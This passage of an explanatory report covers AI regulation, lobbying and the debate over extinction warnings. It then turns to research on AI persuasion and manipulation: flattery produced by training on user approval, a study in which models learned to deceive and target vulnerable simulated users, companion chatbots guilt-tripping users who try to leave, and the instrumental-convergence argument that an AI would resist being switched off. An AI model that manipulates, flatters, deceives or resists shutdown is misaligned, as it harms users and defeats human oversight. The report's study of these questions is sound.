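New York also weakened its RAISE Act before it became law. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million.

### Laws on present harms

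If bills on severe risks displaced bills on present harms, the effect should be visible in California, where the legislature has taken up both. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, the kind that people treat as friends or partners. He vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots the same day, but his objection was that it might keep children from using chatbots at all.

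The 2026 session dealt mostly with present harms. On 10 September, two days after Coxon's resignation, Newsom signed SB 1119. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits, and it sets default limits on how long a child can chat (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). On 30 September, after three weeks of news about extinction, he signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He had vetoed another version a year earlier.

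The test is imperfect. Legislators had passed these bills by 31 August, so the September warnings could have influenced only the governor's decisions. But extinction warnings had been in the news since 2023, and the legislature still worked on chatbots and employment.

The legislature also sent Newsom bills on AI in medicine that would address some of the problems Obermeyer and colleagues, among others, found. One would make developers of diagnostic and treatment software look for foreseeable bias and reduce it. Another would protect health workers who override the software's advice, and stop developers from citing those workers' choices as a defence when patients sue.

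Congress has passed much less, but its main AI law of recent years also addresses a present harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

| Law | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Severe risks | Vetoed, September 2024 |
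| California SB 53 | Severe risks | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Severe risks | Signed in a weaker form, December 2025 |
| US Take It Down Act | Sexual deepfakes and other intimate images | Signed, May 2025 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Signed, October 2025 |
| California SB 1119 | Children and companion chatbots | Signed, September 2026 |
| California SB 947 | Automated discipline and dismissal | Signed, September 2026, after the veto of another version |

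The critics have a better case in Europe. The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for the most capable general-purpose models because of the "systemic" risks they might pose, and those duties began to apply in August 2025. The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, cover many of the harms the critics care about. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

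The rules on severe risks came into effect while the Commission was trying to delay the rules on present harms. But its reasons were that technical standards were late and that companies needed simpler rules. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked that July for a two-year pause because they were worried about compliance costs and competition, not superintelligence.

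### The same opponents

Industry lobbying explains more of this record than competition between the two kinds of bill does. While developers were getting SB 53 weakened, technology companies were also trying to soften chatbot laws. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that Google helped write state safety rules while seeking exemptions for some of its main products. CalChamber, which represents Californian businesses, led the opposition to SB 947. It complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

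The two kinds of law did not always have the same opponents. CalChamber speaks for employers in general, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But in 2025 several large technology companies supported a plan in Congress to bar states from regulating AI for up to ten years, which could have blocked both kinds of law. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 cases in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Lobbying was likely at these events, so the total does not show how common capture is in AI policy generally. The findings do suggest that companies have many ways to influence rules without mentioning extinction.

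Osborne's claim that governments treat AI firms as strategic assets is partly right about Washington. Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves, and Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, describes him as a supporter of rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. This national security argument for leniency relies on fear of a rival country, not fear of AI. The Pentagon rejected Coxon's warning, according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. Osborne expected deference to the companies, but legislators in California and New York who acted on catastrophic risk gave them new duties. California also gave children injured by violations of SB 1119 the right to sue.

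### Fear as a sales pitch

A company's failure to get the laws it wants doesn't show that it didn't try. Seymour uses the word "criti-hype", which the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and also adds to it. Saying that a product might destroy humanity implies that it is immensely powerful, and Seymour thinks investors take this as a reason to spend a large share of society's resources on it. The danger also becomes a reason to build the product, on the argument that if someone is going to create a superintelligence, it should be a conscientious company.

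Bender made a similar complaint to the BBC in May 2026, reproduced in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In June 2023, Gebru had questioned why anyone should trust people who praised AI's potential and then switched to warning about it. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (*Fortune*, 2026), Serazio also argued that a warning can work as an advertisement.

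None of this requires anyone to lie, and Seymour and Ball both accept that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. The think tank R Street uses an old theory of regulation called "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how sincere people can help self-interested ones. Baptists campaigned to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers gained because they could sell alcohol illegally. R Street, which is sceptical of AI regulation, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

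The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture, argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect this in AI: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

Critics disagree about which rules the AI companies want, though. Gebru says they want to regulate themselves. Sacks suspected them of wanting government rules that suit them. A common version of his charge is that large companies want rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow. A company can hardly be seeking both self-regulation and favorable government rules through the same law.

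SB 53 fits the second charge poorly. Its main duties apply only to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover Anthropic but not a start-up. Gebru's version has more support. Several executives signed the voluntary standards at the White House less than three weeks after calling for slower development. People who want binding limits on a deadly technology would not normally be satisfied with voluntary standards, although these may have been all the administration would offer.

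### What the warnings cost the companies

The evidence is mixed on whether companies gain from extinction warnings and whether they avoid saying anything against their own interests. We would expect both if fear is good for business.

Coxon's denial that the fear was a marketing stunt is not strong evidence by itself, because a marketer would say the same. But he was leaving the industry and accusing two former employers of recklessness, so he had no obvious commercial motive. People on the right also attacked his motives. Marcus mentions a widely shared thread that portrayed Coxon, without real evidence, as a Democratic operative.

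The share market fell on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reported that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD closed down 3.3% and 4%. If the warnings were meant to raise the value of AI companies, they appear to have failed.

Other companies' shares rose that morning, however. Alphabet, which owns Google, gained almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that chipmakers depend on other companies' spending. If progress slowed, Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had. A slowdown might therefore benefit some of the companies most able to bring one about.

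There are other reasons the fall is weak evidence about motives. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that day, and investors expected higher interest rates. They also seem to have reacted to the prospect of less spending on chips, which is different from a prediction of extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded, so share prices could not show whether the warnings had helped or hurt them.

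Lobbying is better evidence, because it shows what companies do when a warning might lead to a binding rule. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that powerful models should need a government licence, and signed the statement on extinction the same month. OpenAI's opposition a year later is hard to explain if the warnings were a plan to get strict rules passed. The company may have wanted to seem responsible without giving up much, or it may have believed in the danger and disliked the bill. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047, then said that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed the costs, so a single motive is unlikely to explain every company's behaviour.

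### The lawsuit of November 2026

The companies' opponents can also use the warnings in court. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026).

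The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice for breaching another legal duty. Swenson reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property, such as computer systems. They cite as evidence cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that the technology could someday destroy humanity. They argue in the complaint that no other industry may treat the development of products that "could kill us all" as inevitable.

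AI leaders have often warned publicly that AI could be catastrophic. Swenson recalls that Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". A company that has publicly said its product could kill people will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Such warnings are therefore a legally risky way to advertise, and corporate lawyers usually try to prevent them.

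No court has ruled on the case, and an order to halt an entire industry would be extraordinary. The warnings may cost the companies only legal fees. But Osborne and Gebru want courts to hold AI companies responsible under existing law, and this case is an attempt to do that, helped by the extinction warnings.

The coalition also includes groups that campaign for children's online safety and consumer protection, so the lawsuit does not divide neatly between present harms and existential risk. The plaintiffs say they have had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from AI. This resembles the distraction argument, except that the groups blame the companies' models for the diversion, not the people warning about them. They also have a legal reason to claim a diversion, since California's law requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property as a result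 of the practice it challenges.

### A useful claim can be true

The plaintiffs' statement about their resources helps their case, but it may still be accurate. An extinction warning that helps a company may also be accurate, just as fire is a real danger even though smoke alarm companies profit from people's fear of it.

A speaker's motive matters when the evidence for a claim is the speaker's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and that an executive with something to gain would warn of it 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, leading to 90 true warnings, and absent in 900, leading to 540 false ones. Only 90 of the 630 warnings would be true, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

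Now suppose the warning comes from someone with nothing to gain, who would give it 90% of the time if the danger were real and only 10% of the time if it were not. There would be 90 true warnings and 90 false ones, so the listener's estimate of the chance that the danger is real should rise to 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much a motive can reduce the value of a warning.

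If the executive would give the warning whether or not the danger was real, the listener should ignore it and keep their estimate at 10%. The estimate should fall below 10% only if executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is, and critics who call the warnings marketing have not shown that. Proof that Altman or Amodei was selling something would therefore not, by itself, be a reason to lower the estimate.

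## Whether current systems manipulate people

People talking to a chatbot often cannot tell what its developers trained it to achieve. Experiments with tens of thousands of people show that language models can change opinions. There is less evidence on how often the chatbots people use every day do so through manipulation.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, define persuasion as altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter. That covers both a teacher's explanation and a con artist's pitch. Deception means leading someone to believe something false. Manipulation means changing what people believe or do by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, and it can work without any false statements. For example, a salesman who brings up a customer's recent bereavement to sell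 life insurance may be telling the truth.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by software in terms of four features:

- incentive, or whether influencing people increases the reward the system receives in training;
- intent, or whether the influence is part of a systematic pattern that serves some objective;
- covertness, or how far people are unaware of what the system is trying to change in them;
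- harm, or whether they end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

A recommender system trained to maximise viewing time has an incentive to steer people into a long video series, because viewers who have already spent hours on a series may keep watching without enjoying it. However, the system may never learn to do this.

Covertness and harm are both hard to define. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a 2026 paper on warning users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to tying manipulation closely to covertness. A chatbot that openly begs a lonely user to stay hides very little but may still exploit the user's guilt. As for harm, changing the default on an organ donor form can greatly increase registrations by exploiting people's inertia, and many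 would call the result good.

Whether a mindless system can manipulate people depends mostly on whether it can have intent. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if observers can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that this implies nothing about its moral status. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in a way that keeps its influence over people. By this standard, a chatbot trained to win approval could manipulate users without meaning to in the ordinary sense.

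### How far a conversation moves opinion

Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 2,300 people chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

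All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The models mostly relied on politeness and evidence, and they were much less persuasive without evidence. In Canada, a conversation with the model supporting Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, made people 7.2 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him. When the researchers told the model to avoid facts, the increase was 2.5 points.

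*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a model persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, worked worse than the simple instruction.

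The researchers also trained a program on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the program chose one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, so a campaign would not need a leading company's best model to be persuasive.

The most persuasive settings were also less accurate, with fact-checking finding nearly 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with about 16% in the average condition. When the researchers asked one version of GPT-4o for facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have changed minds, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the one on voters, suspects that a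 model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

Many people fear that AI will exploit personal data to persuade people. Salvi and colleagues tested this with 900 people, who debated topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received details about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in debates against a person who lacked them.

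The 2025 article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the details than without them. But *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error, and the corrected difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the much larger British experiments, personalisation added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So far, the number of plausible claims a chatbot can make looks like a bigger concern than its knowledge of the listener.

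Newer models have also beaten skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

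| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

Speed explains much of the difference. The AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

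Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

Most of this is persuasion rather than manipulation, because the models argued openly for a position. But an unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. People can't check claims that fast, so the method comes close to bypassing their judgement even when each claim is relevant.

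People can still resist persuasion by AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

### From survey answers to actions

People can rate a candidate more highly, or say they intend to vote, without then voting. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore tested whether 14,779 British adults would sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and submit the form. A persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

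The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures, so a shift in a survey is a poor guide to how many people will act. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had.

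The experiments with expert persuaders also measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects faded. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the shift in the American election experiment remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

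Paid participants also have a reason to keep talking. Vargiu and Nai point out that in a real campaign, people hear many competing messages and can ignore any source. Petitions and small donations are also easy to agree to, so success with them doesn't show that a chatbot could as easily change someone's decision about a vaccine. But people who consult the same chatbot every day may encounter its arguments far more often than anyone in these experiments did.

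### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion without paying participants or telling them they were being studied. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success by counting "deltas", symbols that users award to comments that change their view.

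The accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but said that they had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it.

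The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to 'stricter review'*. The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish, after Reddit condemned the experiment and its users objected, 404 Media reported in *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

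A draft had already circulated, but no finished paper followed, so the results are weak evidence of how well AI persuades people in everyday settings. A delta also shows only that someone found an argument good at the time. The experiment does show how easily a small team could insert invented people into a public discussion. The comments were manipulative by most definitions, but the researchers were the manipulators because they had chosen the goal and the method. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without deceiving the forum's users.

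### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. It can arise without anyone asking for it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to skip a friend's wedding. The chatbot writes two replies, one reassuring and one saying that the friend had reason to be hurt, and a human rater picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second program, called a reward model, to score replies by predicting which ones people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. If raters choose reassurance slightly more often than is warranted, the reward model learns to overvalue it, and the chatbot learns to provide it.

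A slight preference can become a strong habit. In a standard mathematical model of this training, the odds of a flattering reply rather than a frank one change as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × (p ÷ (1 − p))<sup>1/β</sup>

Here p is the share of raters who prefer the flattering reply, and β is a setting that limits how far training can move the chatbot from its earlier behaviour. In an invented example, the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either reply, 55% of raters prefer the flattering one, and β is 0.1. Training to the theoretical end point would raise the odds of flattery from 1 to (0.55 ÷ 0.45)<sup>10</sup>, or about 7.4, so the chatbot would flatter the user about 88% of the time. Developers also reward accuracy and usually stop training earlier, but the example shows how a 55–45 split among raters can make a chatbot flatter users far more often than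 not.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably contributed by weakening the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Training on users' approval can also teach a model to single out the users it can manipulate. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A test that sampled a few dozen conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the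 experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often chatbots on the market behave this way.

Chatbots on the market flatter people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

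Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view, which may partly explain the result.

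Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training the next model on such ratings could make it more sycophantic, and a company that removed the flattery might lose users to one that kept it.

The experiment measured what people intended to do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised. It also compared two chatbots, so it does not show whether talking to the sycophantic one was worse than talking to a loyal friend, who might also have taken the user's side.

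The systems have changed since 2025, but the concern about hidden aims remains. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites research by Shen and colleagues, who found that AI agents pursuing hidden incentives could measurably change people's beliefs in everyday conversations about advice. The changes were short-term, and researchers had given the agents their incentives.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

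Companies that run companion chatbots have a more obvious reason to keep users talking, because they often earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how these chatbots respond when someone tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play a human user on six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After a short conversation, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply, collecting 200 replies from each app.

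The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In some, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it emotionally. In others, it pressed the user with questions or carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

When a chatbot says it will be hurt if the user leaves, it gives the user a reason to stay. If the chatbot has no feelings, that reason is false and the reply exploits the user's kindness. Suleyman's proposal that chatbots should never claim to suffer would rule out some of these replies.

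The companies may not have designed their chatbots to plead with users who say goodbye. Human writing contains many examples of people pleading with someone not to go, and a model trained on it may simply imitate them. Training that rewards keeping users longer could then reinforce the habit. Outsiders cannot tell from the replies alone which explanation is right, but a company could by checking what it rewarded in training. Whatever the cause, the company can test how its chatbot responds to a goodbye and change that response.

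### Delusions

Some people have developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", but it is not an established diagnosis, and the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* treats it as a proposed construct. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest a provisional mechanism in which a person's existing vulnerabilities and heavy use combine with a chatbot's sycophancy and confident falsehoods. A sycophantic chatbot may agree with a person's strange new belief and add details to it, whereas a friend might express doubts.

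Case reports show why it is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused someone's psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the chatbot may have made it worse without starting it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His illness may have drawn him to the chatbot, which may then have interfered with his recovery.

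*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months before she arrived at hospital. The chatbot had told her that her crush liked her back, and its replies to her questions about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. However, she also had a slight fever and had not slept for a week, and doctors investigated possible physical causes. The messages make it plausible that the chatbot shaped the content of her delusions, even if something else caused the illness.

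### What OpenAI's figures mean

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many of its users showed signs of serious distress in a given week. The approximate numbers below are based on its statement that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT weekly.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
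| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The categories can overlap, so adding the numbers together could count some people twice. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. A small error in the method could therefore change the totals by hundreds of thousands of people. The totals also leave out users in distress who never mention it to a chatbot.

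The figures show how many people might be at risk from a bad reply, but not how many became ill because of ChatGPT. Many users would have been in distress anyway. If about 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, a rough figure for the general population, 800 million people would have some 200,000 new cases a year even if chatbots had no effect. Many more would already be living with such a disorder. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis, and a good reply may lead them to seek help.

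Researchers could not ethically test whether chatbots cause delusions by assigning vulnerable people to one that encourages them, but companies often change their models, which allows comparisons over time. OpenAI could compare signs of psychosis among the same users before, during and after the sycophantic update of April 2025. A rise that began with the update and ended when OpenAI withdrew it would be much stronger evidence of causation than any weekly total. However, the update lasted only a few days, and a delusion may take months to develop.

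### Suicides and the lawsuits

Families have sued over deaths, alleging that chatbots contributed to them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025, a judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her lawsuit and several others, before any jury had decided what part the chatbots played.

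In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had evaded its safeguards and that he had been at risk before he used it. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in California that November, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

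These cases have better records than most claims about harm from social media, because the conversations are saved. A jury can read what the chatbot wrote and judge whether a responsible company would have allowed it. The transcripts can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. But the jury may only have to decide whether negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, as in Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube.

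### Manipulation without a mind

If a companion app makes someone feel guilty and they stay up late as a result, they lose sleep whether or not the app intended it. People who deny that chatbots have minds may still conclude that a chatbot cannot manipulate anyone, and they are right by definition if manipulation requires a conscious wish to control someone.

People do not always require evidence of a deliberate plan before calling someone manipulative, either. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Baron, who argues that a person can manipulate others without being aware of intending to, if they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A man may manipulate his family by sulking until they give in, while sincerely believing he is only upset.

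Influence also doesn't seem to depend on planning around another person's mind. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) tested persuaders in a game where people chose between policy proposals. Each person had assigned values, such as liking safety and disliking rapid development, and saw only some of the facts. A persuader with a good theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows and wants, could identify which missing facts would matter to that person. As the title indicates, language models could persuade without planning in this way.

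The simulated experiment by Williams and Carroll is the clearest evidence that manipulation does not require a mind. A random fault would affect all users alike, but their models targeted the few who would reward manipulation. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to mean this kind of systematic pattern serving an objective, which can be explained without assuming that the models experience anything. The evidence from everyday chatbots is less conclusive. Their flattery makes users less willing to apologise, at least briefly, but researchers have not shown that the chatbots target vulnerable people as the models in the experiment did.

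The distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain "purposefully" manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* argues that purpose should not mean humanlike reasoning and planning. Otherwise, a company could defend a harmful chatbot by pointing out that it has no mind.

Carroll and colleagues insist that attributing intent to a system does not relieve its designers of responsibility, which partly answers Ball's worry about language that blames the machine. A company that trains a chatbot on users' approval chooses what to reward. After the experiments on sycophancy and OpenAI's withdrawn update, it would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the flattery.

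## Whether danger requires consciousness or a will, and what current systems have done

A companion app can cost someone a night's sleep without wanting anything, but many people think that only a conscious being could threaten humanity.

### Danger without experience

The 1918 influenza virus killed tens of millions of people, though it had no nervous system and no aims. A chess program beats its opponent whether or not it experiences anything. In a bank run, depositors who only want their money back can destroy a bank without any of them wishing to.

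These comparisons are imperfect because a virus cannot plan, a chess program can do nothing beyond the board, and a market, though not itself conscious, is made up of conscious people. Trading software is a closer match. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped to drive American share prices down sharply within minutes, though no program was designed to cause a crash. Prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon.

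Richards and colleagues deny that intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They point to the Late Devonian period, when land plants spread rapidly and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped cause a mass extinction that eliminated three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants. The example supports their claim that intelligence is not what makes a species deadly, and it also shows that a species can be deadly without a mind.

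Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the danger a program poses depends on its competence, and that consciousness adds nothing to it. If an analyst reads a program's code and finds that it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity, learning that the program will also be conscious doesn't change the prediction.

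Programs already plan well in chess and software engineering, and nobody has identified a point at which further progress would require conscious experience. This weakens the objection that flexible planning needs consciousness, and that a program without it could therefore never be competent enough to be dangerous.

### Whether a system without drives would seek power

A better reply is that mindless things can kill but would not struggle for control. Animals compete out of hunger, fear and ambition. A program has none of these, so it would presumably stop if people blocked its way. LeCun makes the same point in his remarks about orangutans.

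The main argument against this reply is instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is worth having only as a means to something else, as money is for most people. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones, and Bostrom argued the same in 2014. Swoboda and colleagues list four: staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities, and protecting one's present goals from change. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no fear of death.

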